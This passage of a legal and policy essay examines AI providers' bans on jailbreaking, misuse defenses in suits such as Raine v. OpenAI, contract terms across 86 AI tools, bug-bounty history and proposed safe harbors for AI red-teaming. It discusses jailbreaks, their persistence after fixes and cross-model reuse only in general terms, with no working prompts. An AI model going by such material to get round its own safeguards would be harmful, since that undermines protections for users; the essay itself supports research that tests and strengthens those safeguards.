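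The same ban can also hurt the provider. A provider that forbids jailbreaking evidently expects people to try it, so it will struggle to call a jailbreak unforeseeable, especially if its staff have watched users do it for years without closing their accounts. Many American courts also let juries treat a company's own safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care required. The user's lawyer could then ask why the provider wrote the rule but barely enforced it.

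### The misuse defense in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in the spring of 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims of defective design, failure to warn and negligence, none of which depends on a contract. According to Fortune (2025), the parents allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but didn't end them.

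In its answer, filed on November 25, 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also said that he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it (Claims Journal, 2025). *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* quotes the company's argument that, if anything had to count as a cause, it was his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT.

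OpenAI cited terms that require users under 18 to have a parent's consent and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. It also raised comparative fault and Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for other people's content, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act", as Carrier Management (2025) reports.

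The age rule is an awkward basis for a defense. If OpenAI let a 16-year-old use ChatGPT without checking for a parent's consent, the breach reflects OpenAI's enforcement as much as his conduct. Minors in California can also usually cancel their contracts, although the defenses of misuse and comparative fault don't require a valid contract.

The self-harm rule has a different weakness, because OpenAI can hardly argue that it didn't foresee conversations it trains its product to handle. Its *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), which it published on the day of the filing, describes safeguards for people, "especially teens", whose conversations turn sensitive.

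The circumvention clause probably helps OpenAI more, because someone who deliberately gets past a refusal has at least seen the refusal. But a jury might also ask how easily a distressed teenager could get past one, and whether OpenAI knew this. The 100 directions to seek help show that ChatGPT repeatedly gave the right advice, which could help OpenAI, but they also suggest that it repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation.

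No court appears to have ruled on the misuse defense. On January 30, 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy grouped 13 cases, including Raine, for joint handling, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 cases and reports that Murphy paused them until a trial judge took over.

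Two rulings in other cases have gone against chatbot companies, though neither settles how much a user's breach of the terms matters. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause a suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the parallel state cases wouldn't resolve all the claims in the federal suit. Earlier, another judge let most of a family's claims against Character.AI proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

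### The "hacked" claim against the New York Times

OpenAI had already invoked its terms in a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and presented examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles almost word for word. In February 2024 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss some claims and alleged that the Times had paid someone to hack its products. It said the newspaper got these results only after tens of thousands of attempts and by using deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms. The Times's lawyer answered that the newspaper had simply used ChatGPT to look for evidence of copying.

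OpenAI doesn't appear to have turned the accusation into a legal claim for hacking or breach of contract. After *Van Buren*, a hacking claim over prompts typed into a chatbot would have been weak. OpenAI's more serious argument was that if ChatGPT reproduces articles only after thousands of strange prompts, ordinary readers seldom get them that way, and the Times has lost less than it claims. But that argument doesn't depend on the terms of service, since the prompts would have been just as unusual if OpenAI had allowed them.

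The examples stayed in the case despite the accusation. American civil courts don't generally exclude evidence just because someone broke a website's terms to get it. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let the main copyright claims proceed, including the claim that OpenAI had contributed to infringement by its users. He treated the widely publicized examples as supporting the allegation that OpenAI knew, or had reason to know, about such infringement.

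The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymized chat logs, which could show how often ordinary users received passages from articles. OpenAI filed an amended answer in December 2025, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI files amended answers to complaints in News MDL case* (2025), and the case is still pending.

The Times had the resources to dispute OpenAI's claim that it had hacked anything. A graduate student accused of the same thing might well withdraw the findings without OpenAI ever having to prove it.

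### Flagged accounts and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two members of her family in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then six people at a local school and herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI said that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had considered whether to tell the police. They decided against it because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold.

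Van Rootselaar got around the ban with a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police had named her, according to The Canadian Press (2026). OpenAI has since said that it would report the original account if it discovered it today, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. DW quotes a statement in which Altman apologized for not alerting the police.

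OpenAI acknowledges all of this, but the plaintiffs allege more. Families of victims filed seven lawsuits in California. One, on behalf of a badly injured 12-year-old, alleges that a safety team urged management to notify the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). Staff and students at the school filed another 30 suits in September, according to *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026).

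The new complaints described in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) allege that OpenAI's investigators saw "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and that its global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, overruled them. These allegations contradict OpenAI's account of what its reviewers concluded, and no court has decided which is right.

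OpenAI has asked the California court to dismiss the suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Canadian courts also cap damages for pain and suffering, which may be another reason for the request. But OpenAI faces litigation in British Columbia too, where the province has sued it for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

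American law doesn't generally require people to warn strangers about someone dangerous, but it makes exceptions for certain relationships. The California Supreme Court held in 1976 that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. It is unclear whether a chatbot company has a similar duty.

In a case over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and that it had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The first argument is much harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI's staff had reviewed the account.

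Plaintiffs have tried other ways of turning a provider's own safety work into a legal duty. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim for negligent undertaking. Under this theory, someone who undertakes to protect others must use reasonable care, at least if failing to do so increases the danger or people relied on the protection. A provider that announces it screens for threats might therefore become responsible for screening with reasonable care.

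An anonymous woman is suing OpenAI over her ex-boyfriend's harassment, partly on a theory of negligent entrustment, which usually concerns things like lending a car to a known drunk driver. Her *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions and that OpenAI flagged his account and then restored it. In April 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order didn't decide whether OpenAI was liable. If the claim succeeds, though, providers will have a reason to distrust appeals. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, and a plaintiff could question any of those decisions.

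A federal court ruled in 1991 that CompuServe, an online service, wasn't responsible for a defamatory newsletter it hadn't reviewed. Four years later, a New York court treated a rival, Prodigy, as the publisher of its users' messages, partly because it had moderated its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 partly to stop courts from penalizing services for moderating. But a chatbot writes its own answers, so the statute may not protect its provider, and moderation could again become a legal risk.

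### The Florida attorney general's suit

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and under common law. These claims, too, are allegations that no court has yet tested at trial.

A deception claim alleges that what a company told the public doesn't match what it did. Usage policies are part of what providers tell the public, and Henderson and Lemley found that companies also cite them to officials as protection against misuse. A provider that describes a ban as a safeguard while knowing that it seldom acts on violations gives an attorney general a possible basis for such a claim. The provider in Raine uses its ban to shift blame toward the user, but a state could cite the same ban in a consumer protection case as a promise that the company didn't keep.

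### What the terms of 86 AI tools contain

Most AI providers also use their contracts to limit what users can sue for. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, combined a venture capital firm's list of the 50 most visited generative AI websites with a technology law firm's list of tools its clients wanted to follow. Removing duplicates and unsuitable products left 86 tools. Research assistants downloaded the terms between January and May 2025. At least two assistants coded each set, and Newman and Sawicki resolved any differences.

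| Term | Tools | Share of 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitration instead of court for users' claims | 47 | 54.7% |
| Waiver of class actions | 44 | 51.2% |
| Waiver of negligence claims | 73 | 84.9% |
| Cap or fixed limit on damages | 72 | 83.7% |
| Exclusion of some types of damages, such as punitive damages | 83 | 96.5% |
| User must cover the provider's losses from certain claims | 75 | 87.2% |
| Changes without the other party's agreement | 83 | 96.5% |

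The paper's introduction gives lower figures for the first two rows, 51% and 47%, but the percentages in its results match the counts. On either set of figures, these terms are less common than an earlier study found among other online businesses, where 66% required arbitration and 65% had class waivers. Of the 47 AI tools that require arbitration, 31 let users go to small claims court, and OpenAI lets ChatGPT users opt out within 30 days.

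The limits on how much money a user can recover are harsher. Most combine a fixed sum with the amount the user has paid. Those that use only a fixed sum range from $50 to $500. A user who lost $100,000 would have little reason to hire a lawyer to recover $500.

Newman and Sawicki studied what the contracts contain but not whether courts enforce them. California, for example, doesn't let a company use a contract to excuse its own fraud or gross negligence. But a term that a court would reject can still discourage people who don't know it's unenforceable. The study also counts each tool equally, so an obscure image editor affects the percentages as much as ChatGPT does.

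These clauses protect providers much better against claims from their own customers than against claims from anyone else. The students who were in the Tumbler Ridge school during the shooting didn't agree to arbitrate or to limit their claims to $100, and state attorneys general aren't parties to the user's contract either. The contract therefore often does the least to limit the largest claims.

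The provider may try to recover such losses from the user through an indemnification clause, as xAI is attempting in its suit over sexualized images. Of the 75 sets of terms with such a clause, 64 apply it when the user breaks the terms. Newman and Sawicki warn that a provider's restraint may not last. If copyright judgments bankrupted an AI company, the trustee managing its assets, including its legal claims, might feel obliged to pursue former users whom the company would have left alone.

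### Whether to enforce, ignore or rewrite a clause

Suppose a provider is deciding whether to screen conversations for threats of violence. Let *p* be the chance that a court holds it liable for an attack by a user it never screened, and *k* the chance if it had flagged the user and done too little. Assume that screening flags every attacker and prevents a share *d* of the attacks. Leaving aside its cost, screening lowers the provider's expected liability only if

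(1 − *d*) × *k* < *p*

If, for illustration, *p* is 10% and *k* is 40%, screening has to prevent more than 75% of attacks before it helps the provider in court. A ban that users can evade by opening a second account is unlikely to do that, so a provider that cared only about lawsuits would prefer not to screen.

But a provider that stores conversations can't rely on not having read them, because after an attack plaintiffs can obtain the logs and ask why nobody did. This raises *p*. If *p* were 35%, screening would only have to prevent more than 12.5% of attacks. The provider can also lower *k* by acting sensibly on what it finds. Reporting every flagged user to the police wouldn't be sensible, because when a violation is rare, most flags can be wrong even if the classifier is accurate.

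OpenAI has responded to these cases with more enforcement. It announced parental controls after the Raine suit and promised better detection of returning users after Tumbler Ridge. American courts generally don't accept later safety improvements as proof of earlier negligence, so making such changes is less risky for a defendant. However, California's version of this rule doesn't cover strict product liability.

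The incentives are different for a ban on jailbreaking. A provider loses almost nothing by keeping the clause and can still argue that the user was at fault. Enforcing it against every academic would do little to prevent suits like those over Adam Raine or Tumbler Ridge, which don't involve researchers. Ignoring a jailbreak is legally risky for the provider mainly when the same conversation shows that someone may get hurt. Liability therefore gives the provider a reason to forbid all jailbreaking and concentrate enforcement on the dangerous cases, even if it has no interest in free testing or in keeping abusers guessing.

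A provider could easily rewrite the clause, since nearly all of these contracts let the provider change the terms on its own. An exception for good-faith research would also leave most of the misuse defense intact, because a teenager in crisis wouldn't qualify for it. The main legal risk is that a researcher publishes a jailbreak, someone else uses it to do harm, and the victim argues that the provider authorized the research. The victim could make a similar argument about research the provider knowingly tolerated, but written permission is much easier to prove, so a cautious lawyer might advise leaving the exception out. A provider could reduce that risk by requiring researchers to report flaws privately and give it time to fix them before publishing.

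## How bug bounties turned tolerated hacking into authorized testing

Software companies once had similar reasons to avoid giving written permission to hack their products, and few gave it. Someone who found a flaw could report it and hope for thanks, or publish it and risk a lawsuit. Today many companies publish rules under which outsiders may attack their systems, and some pay for the flaws those outsiders find.

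### From lawsuits to invitations

In 2002 Hewlett-Packard threatened a small research group, SnoSoft, with legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and the federal hacking law, the CFAA, after a member posted code that exploited a flaw in one of its operating systems. The company backed down within days. In 2005 Cisco went to court over Michael Lynn's conference talk about its routers, and Lynn agreed to a court order barring him from discussing the material again. In 2008 Boston's transit authority got a court order to stop three MIT students from presenting weaknesses in its fare cards. A judge lifted the order ten days later, after the conference had ended.

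Other researchers reported flaws without trouble, but they depended on each company's goodwill. Around 2000, a hacker known as Rain Forest Puppy published a disclosure policy that gave a company five working days to answer a report before the researcher could go public. No company had to accept the policy, so researchers who followed it were still tolerated without clear authorization.

Netscape offered rewards for finding flaws in a test version of its browser in 1995, and Mozilla began paying for flaws in 2004. People could run this software on their own computers, so they hardly needed permission to test it. Testing a website means using someone else's server, which hacking laws restrict. Microsoft said in 2008 that it wouldn't sue people who responsibly reported flaws in its online services. Google started paying for flaws in its websites in 2010, and Facebook followed in 2011.

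US officials also came to treat outside researchers as partners, according to SC Magazine, after once considering their work unwelcome and possibly illegal. In the spring of 2016, the Defense Department ran a trial called Hack the Pentagon. More than 1,400 people registered and found 138 valid flaws, at a total cost of about $150,000.

Companies that invited hackers to test their systems didn't always give them legal permission. The legal scholar Amit Elazari argued in 2018 that many bounty terms left participants open to legal claims for hacking, in some cases because the company's ordinary terms still forbade the testing. Elazari became a founding member of disclose.io, which offers companies standard wording. According to its website, the project merged earlier efforts by Rain Forest Puppy, Bugcrowd, Dropbox, the Justice Department and others. For full protection, disclose.io requires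 a company to authorize the research under hacking laws, exempt it from anti-circumvention law and the company's own terms, and acknowledge the researcher's good faith.

On September 2, 2020, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2020) ordered civilian federal agencies to publish policies inviting reports of flaws. Agencies had 180 days to comply, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and could not use threatening language in the policies, according to Bradbury's *CISA launches security bug reporting program*. HackerOne, which runs bounty programs for other organizations, introduced a standard statement in November 2022. KAYAK, GitLab and Yahoo were among the first to adopt it, according to HackerOne (2022). HackerOne hoped at the time to make the statement the default eventually, and now turns it on for every new program unless the customer opts out.

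### The parts of a disclosure policy

A vulnerability disclosure policy sets out how outsiders may look for flaws in an organization's systems and report them. A bug bounty adds payment. Suppose an online shopper changes a number in a web address and sees another customer's order. The shopper's protection depends on the details of the shop's policy.

The scope determines which systems people may test. Under CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template*, an agency can list either the systems it includes or those it excludes, but within two years of the 2020 order it had to include every system reachable from the internet. A private company has no such duty. If a shop includes its main website but leaves out the separate address where it keeps orders, the policy doesn't protect a customer who tests that address. Adopting HackerOne's statement doesn't change a program's scope.

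Explicit authorization turns tolerated hacking into permitted testing. Under CISA's model wording, the agency "will consider your research to be authorized", which matters because liability under American hacking law depends on authorization. HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement* and the policy IBM (2025) published in February 2025 also waive any of the company's terms that conflict with good-faith research. Without that waiver, a company could invite testing and then punish researchers for breaking its other terms.

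Bug bounty programs authorize testing only under certain conditions. HackerOne defines good-faith research in nearly the same words as the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy, which requires researchers to avoid harming individuals or the public. IBM adds harm to IBM. It probably means damage to its systems, though a researcher with embarrassing findings might wonder whether harm to its reputation counts too. IBM also prohibits flooding its systems with traffic, tricking its staff and extracting data. Under those rules, the shop's customer could confirm the flaw with one order but couldn't download 10,000 to prove how far it went.

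A company and a researcher may disagree about whether the researcher acted in good faith. Under HackerOne's guidance, the company shouldn't decide this alone and can't withdraw protection retroactively. Disclose.io, by contrast, states on its website that the recipient of the report defines good faith. HackerOne's guidance is in a separate FAQ, not in the statement that companies adopt, so a researcher might have trouble enforcing it.

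A policy needs to say where to send reports and what they should contain. CISA requires agencies to accept anonymous reports, and its template promises to acknowledge all other reports within three business days. Agencies also promise to use reports only for defensive purposes. Bradbury adds that CISA won't submit flaws to the government process that can keep them secret for use as weapons.

Time limits determine when the researcher can tell the public. IBM asks for a reasonable period, "as defined by IBM", and recommends waiting until at least 30 days after a fix is available. A researcher who followed that recommendation would wait about 13 months if IBM took a year to fix the flaw, and indefinitely if IBM never fixed it. Many researchers prefer a deadline that runs from the date of the report, traditionally 90 days. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy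 timelines* (2026) cuts the company's window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. According to Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, the change applies from 2027 and was made because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw.

Finally, companies that adopt HackerOne's statement promise not to take legal action against researchers or report them, even for bypassing technical protections. If someone else sues a researcher, the company will make it known that the research was in good faith. IBM makes similar promises and adds that it won't treat such research as a data breach, which may also spare IBM from having to notify regulators.

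Neither text expressly promises to leave the researcher's account open. Waiving the terms removes the most obvious reason to close it, but a company that reserves the right to close accounts for any reason could still do so. Some ordinary businesses offer this protection, known as a technical safe harbor. Walmart promises not to suspend or terminate the accounts of researchers who follow its policy, and State Farm promises not to revoke their access to its applications.

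### How widely companies adopted these policies

According to Casey Ellis, the founder of the bounty company Bugcrowd, only 9% of Fortune 500 companies had a disclosure program in January 2019. Two years later, the security firm Rapid7 (2021) found programs at 99 of the 500, or nearly 20%, and at 46 of the largest 100.

Rapid7 counted every policy, however restrictive, and some companies accept reports without permitting the research that produces them. Citigroup warns readers not to take its program as permission to hack. *The disclose.io Maturity Model* therefore grades programs from 0 to 5. A company reaches level 3 by promising not to sue and level 4 by explicitly authorizing tests. According to the model, most programs are not yet anywhere near safe harbor.

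Legal requirements seem to speed the adoption of disclosure policies. Since April 2024 the UK has required makers of connected devices to provide a way to report flaws. Moor, of the IoT Security Foundation, describes a check of popular devices at 15 large retailers. At nine of them, more than 80% of the manufacturers sampled had a disclosure policy, and at three British retailers every manufacturer sampled had one. A sample of popular brands probably overstates compliance across the industry, since obscure manufacturers have less reason to comply.

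By May 2025, the DoD Cyber Crime Center (2025) had counted 55,958 vulnerabilities from 7,424 researchers since the Defense Department's program began, and had processed 30,384 actionable reports. According to The Record, researchers made 7,058 submissions in 2023 on CISA's platform for civilian agencies, of which 1,094 (about 15%) were valid, and agencies fixed 872 of those (about 80%).

These totals show that outsiders find real flaws and that agencies repair many of them, but not how many reports would have arrived without a promise not to sue or how many attacks the repairs prevented. Legal fear may also be a smaller obstacle than poor treatment. In HackerOne's 2022 survey, 12% of hackers said they had left a flaw unreported because of threatening legal language, while 20% said they had done so because the company had been difficult to work with.

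Reviewing reports has become harder since AI made them easy to write. Google froze part of its open-source bounty in October 2026, as Arntz (2026) reports in *Google pauses open source bug bounty program after rise in AI submissions*. GitHub, the code-hosting site, split its bounty into a public scheme and a private one, according to Hale (2026) in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. The web software project TYPO3 ended its bounty in September after spending the year's budget, but it still accepts reports, credits researchers and coordinates publication.

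TYPO3's decision shows that an organization can stop paying for reports of flaws and still welcome them. Evans (2026), in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub*, finds that researchers are using GitHub's private reporting channel at a record rate. An AI provider worried about the cost of a bounty could also permit testing without paying for it. OpenAI has instead raised its top security reward to $172,000, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

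### What a company cannot promise

A company can waive only its own claims. GitHub warns researchers in its *Rules of Engagement* that it "cannot bind any third party", and CISA tells agencies to leave a vendor's system out of scope unless the vendor agrees to the testing. Likewise, a shop whose customer-service chatbot runs on Claude can authorize people to test the chatbot, but it can't waive Anthropic's ban on jailbreaking Claude.

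A company also cannot bind prosecutors. Its authorization helps a researcher charged under the CFAA, but prosecutors could argue that the researcher went beyond the policy, and the Justice Department can revoke its own promise of restraint. Legislation may also protect few people. The UK's planned defense for security researchers would cover only about 300 of 69,600 researchers, according to *Running With Scissors* (2026) on the disclose.io blog.

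Bounty programs can restrict what researchers say about their findings. In 2017 Kevin Finisterre reported that the drone maker DJI had exposed customers' data, and DJI offered him a $30,000 bounty. Finisterre thought the proposed agreement restricted what he could say and gave him too little protection. DJI's lawyers also raised the CFAA in a letter to him. He gave up the money and published his account. McKesson, an American medical distributor, still forbids researchers who use its program to disclose their findings to anyone outside the company.

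In 2016, two hackers stole data on 57 million Uber passengers and drivers. Uber concealed the crime by paying them $100,000 through its bug bounty program and having them sign nondisclosure agreements. In 2022, a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony. A rule that lets researchers publish after a fixed period makes it harder for companies to pay for this kind of secrecy.

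### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

Facebook had paid outsiders to report security flaws for a decade when it shut down research into political advertising on its platform by New York University's Ad Observatory. Volunteers had installed a browser extension, Ad Observer, which copied the ads they saw and Facebook's explanations of why they saw them. This revealed how advertisers targeted people, which Facebook's public ad archive didn't fully disclose.

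In October 2020 Facebook told the researchers to stop, because its terms forbade automated data collection. They continued, and Facebook left their accounts open for more than nine months. On August 3, 2021, it disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and others on the project. Edelson said this also cut off more than two dozen researchers and journalists who got Facebook data through the team.

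Facebook said the extension collected information about people without their consent, and cited its privacy obligations to the Federal Trade Commission. The researchers replied that those people were advertisers, whose ads were already public. Two days after the ban, a senior official at the commission wrote to Facebook that the commission's order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook could therefore have allowed the project, even if its privacy concerns were legitimate.

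A security bounty would not have protected the team, because the researchers were studying what Facebook chose to show people, not breaking into anything. A promise not to sue would not have helped much either, because Facebook could stop the research by closing their accounts. AI researchers who measure bias or bad medical advice are in much the same position.

Three years earlier, in August 2018, the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, had asked Facebook to add a safe harbor to its terms for journalists and researchers who collected public data automatically or used temporary research accounts. The safe harbor would cover only work that informed the public about matters of public concern and protected users' privacy. Facebook didn't adopt the proposal, and the institute later urged Congress to create a similar protection by law. In a 2024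 post for the institute, Longpre, Kapoor and others compared their own proposal for AI with the Facebook proposal.

In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act instead obliges the largest platforms and search engines to let qualifying researchers use publicly accessible data to study risks to society. ChatGPT's designation as a very large search engine should bring OpenAI under this duty, but the right to collect public data doesn't include permission to jailbreak a model.

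### How model flaws differ from software flaws

An AI provider can copy much of a software disclosure policy almost word for word, including the authorization, the waiver of conflicting terms and the deadline for publication. In January 2026, HackerOne adapted its own statement into a safe harbor for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). But software disclosure policies were written for flaws that are fairly easy to identify, repair and demonstrate without hurting anyone.

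It also assumes that criminals have little to gain from joining. A document published by the Senate Commerce Committee argues that criminals attack whether or not a bounty program exists and gain nothing from joining one. A thief who reports a flaw in a bank's website gives up the chance to exploit it, because the bank can then fix it. But an AI abuser could benefit from an exemption, because it might keep their account open while they extract dangerous answers. Requiring prompt reports would help, but an abuser could report one jailbreak and keep using another.

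Jailbreak fixes are also less certain to work. The online shop can fix its flaw by checking that each order belongs to the customer asking for it, and a second test will show whether the check works. A provider that trains its model against a jailbreak may only make the jailbreak work less often. Suppose training cuts the success rate from 20% to 2% per attempt. If attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times still has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A stricter filter could lower that figure but might block more legitimate questions.

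IBM's recommendation to wait until 30 days after a fix would therefore be a poor model for jailbreaks. The provider could always say it was still improving its safeguards, so the researcher could never be sure that the waiting period had started. A deadline counted from the date of the report avoids this problem, but publication may then expose a flaw that still works.

One jailbreak may work on models from several companies, much as the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws affected chips from several manufacturers. Researchers reported those flaws privately in 2017, and the industry prepared repairs for months before the flaws became public in January 2018. But a researcher who finds a jailbreak in ChatGPT can't tell whether Claude and Grok share it without trying it on them, and OpenAI's permission doesn't cover that. The researcher needs permission from each company just to learn whom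 to warn. If the jailbreak also works on an open-weight model, the developer can release a safer version but can't repair the copies people have already downloaded.

The hardest difference to handle is that evidence of a flaw in an AI system may itself be dangerous. The shop's customer could have proved the flaw with two accounts of their own, without seeing a stranger's order. Someone testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a poison may end up with the instructions. Under CISA's template, researchers must stop once they have confirmed a flaw or encountered sensitive data. An AI provider could similarly tell them to stop at the first clearly dangerous answer and report it privately.

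Researchers who follow that rule can show that a safeguard can fail but can't measure how often it does, because they would have to keep going after the first failure. A provider could let them test the model with a harmless substitute, such as an invented secret that the model has instructions to protect. They could then publish every result, but how well a model guards an invented secret might not predict whether it would refuse to help make a poison.

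## Safe harbors written for AI testing

In a 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise good-faith testers a legal safe harbor against lawsuits and a technical safe harbor that would keep their accounts open.

### The proposals of 2024 and 2025

Most of the legal promise comes from software disclosure policies. The company would authorize the research, waive conflicting terms and give up claims under section 1201. The scope is much wider than in those policies and covers any behavior of the system, even answers that the usage policy forbids. Researchers could study biased advice as well as dangerous instructions. In return, they would report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and stop testing if they came across other people's data. Longpre and colleagues consider it most important that the company not be the sole judge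 of a researcher's good faith.

The technical promise is weaker, since a company would only have to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize the accounts of researchers who follow the rules. It would reinstate any accounts it penalized wrongly, and it couldn't restrict research just because the findings might hurt its interests. That last rule might have protected Reid Southen, whose work exposed Midjourney to copyright claims.

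To keep this promise, a company has to know which accounts belong to researchers. If universities and nonprofits approved the researchers, as the paper suggests, those institutions would be responsible for any misuse of the API keys they handed out. Longpre and colleagues concede that this would achieve little if companies chose only a few partners or left out their critics.

Another proposal is for researchers to register in advance. A university researcher would tell the company who they were, which API key they would use, which forbidden topics they planned to test, and when. If a classifier later flagged the account, staff would look up the registration and check that the researcher belonged to a recognized institution, that the flagged prompts matched the plan, and that the researcher hadn't published flaws without first notifying the company. Staff who still had concerns could suspend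 the account, but they would have to give the institution their reasons. The researcher could then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and might expect an answer within 30 days.

Registration would help reviewers tell careful testers from determined abusers. It would do less for people without an institution or a public name, such as Pliny the Liberator. Even a registered researcher could get into trouble if a surprising result led them to test a topic that wasn't on the form.

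A 2025 follow-up paper with 34 authors, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, dealt with flaws that affect several companies' models. Longpre and Appel summarize its proposals in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Researchers would fill in a standard flaw report. For a harmful answer, the report should include how often the answer appears, because a jailbreak that works once in 50 attempts is a different problem from one that always works. Companies would also pay for reports of safety and trustworthiness flaws, not just security flaws.

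A new coordination center would pass each report to everyone affected. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), which recommends a similar system and a safe harbor for red teamers, gives the example of Meta subscribing to all reports tagged "Llama 3.3". Through the center, a researcher who had jailbroken ChatGPT could alert the makers of Claude and Grok without first breaking their terms to test the same prompt.

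The 2025 proposal also made the legal promise easier to rely on. As Longpre and Appel describe it, a company shouldn't take legal action against a researcher without evidence that the researcher broke its testing rules, so the researcher wouldn't have to prove good faith.

### HackerOne's statement, clause by clause

In January 2026 the bug bounty company HackerOne turned these ideas into a standard text its customers can adopt. Ilona Cohen, its chief legal and policy officer, said the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy had reassured security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Johnson reports in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) that the company had already pressed the department for guidance on AI.

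HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* covers anyone who tests an AI system owned or controlled by a company that has adopted the statement, whether or not the tester belongs to an institution. But the tester must report the research to the company while the company's program is active. Someone who finds nothing wrong may not think to send a report, and a company that closed its program before a report arrived could argue that it owed the tester nothing.

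The research can concern any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". This is much broader than security, so research on a chatbot that gives men and women different medical advice would probably qualify. HackerOne's definition of good-faith security research protects people who access a computer "solely" for testing, but its AI definition omits "solely". This could help a journalist or doctoral student who tests a model partly for an article or thesis.

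Testers must work in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use what they learn primarily to promote the security or safety of the system or its users. A company could use the second condition against research it disliked by arguing that the work protected outsiders instead of users. Southen's findings about Midjourney, for example, mainly helped artists, and the people whose photographs Grok users turned into sexual images did not necessarily use Grok themselves.

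The definition may exclude withholding findings until the company pays, or taking sensitive data. It may also exclude copying a system to build a competing product, so a provider could adopt the statement without weakening its ban on distillation.

The company makes much the same promises as under HackerOne's older statement for software. It waives conflicting terms, though only "on a limited basis", and won't sue or report the tester. If someone else sues, it will vouch for the research, provided the tester asks and the company has the information. Neither statement includes a promise about accounts, so an automated system could close a tester's account before anyone had read the report.

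Unlike the software statement, the AI statement applies only if a customer chooses it. After that, only HackerOne can switch it off, which gives testers some protection if the customer suddenly changes its mind. Adopters get a badge on their program page, but a company could display the badge while leaving its chatbot off the list of systems that people may test.

It is not clear that any major AI developer has adopted the statement. HackerOne (2026) named Anthropic among its customers in the launch announcement but didn't name any adopters. In the record of Anthropic's bounty terms from May 7, 2026, the fields for the AI safe harbor and the software statement are both empty. Anthropic (2026) had marked the software statement as active on an older disclosure program, but it closed that program the same day.

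### What the large providers promise testers

The big providers do pay outsiders to find flaws in AI products, but their public programs mostly leave out ordinary jailbreaks.

| Provider | What the public bounty covers | Jailbreaks and harmful answers | Other ways to report them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Attacks on AI agents, leaks of proprietary information, ways around account controls | Excluded, with case-by-case exceptions | Private bounties and separate reporting channels |
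| Anthropic | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Excluded | An email address, and separate bounties for classifier flaws |
| Google | Three of four categories of prompt attack | Content violations excluded | Separate reporting channels |
| Microsoft (2023 rules for Bing's AI chat) | Security flaws, including attacks that affect other users | Excluded if only the attacker sees the result | Ordinary feedback |

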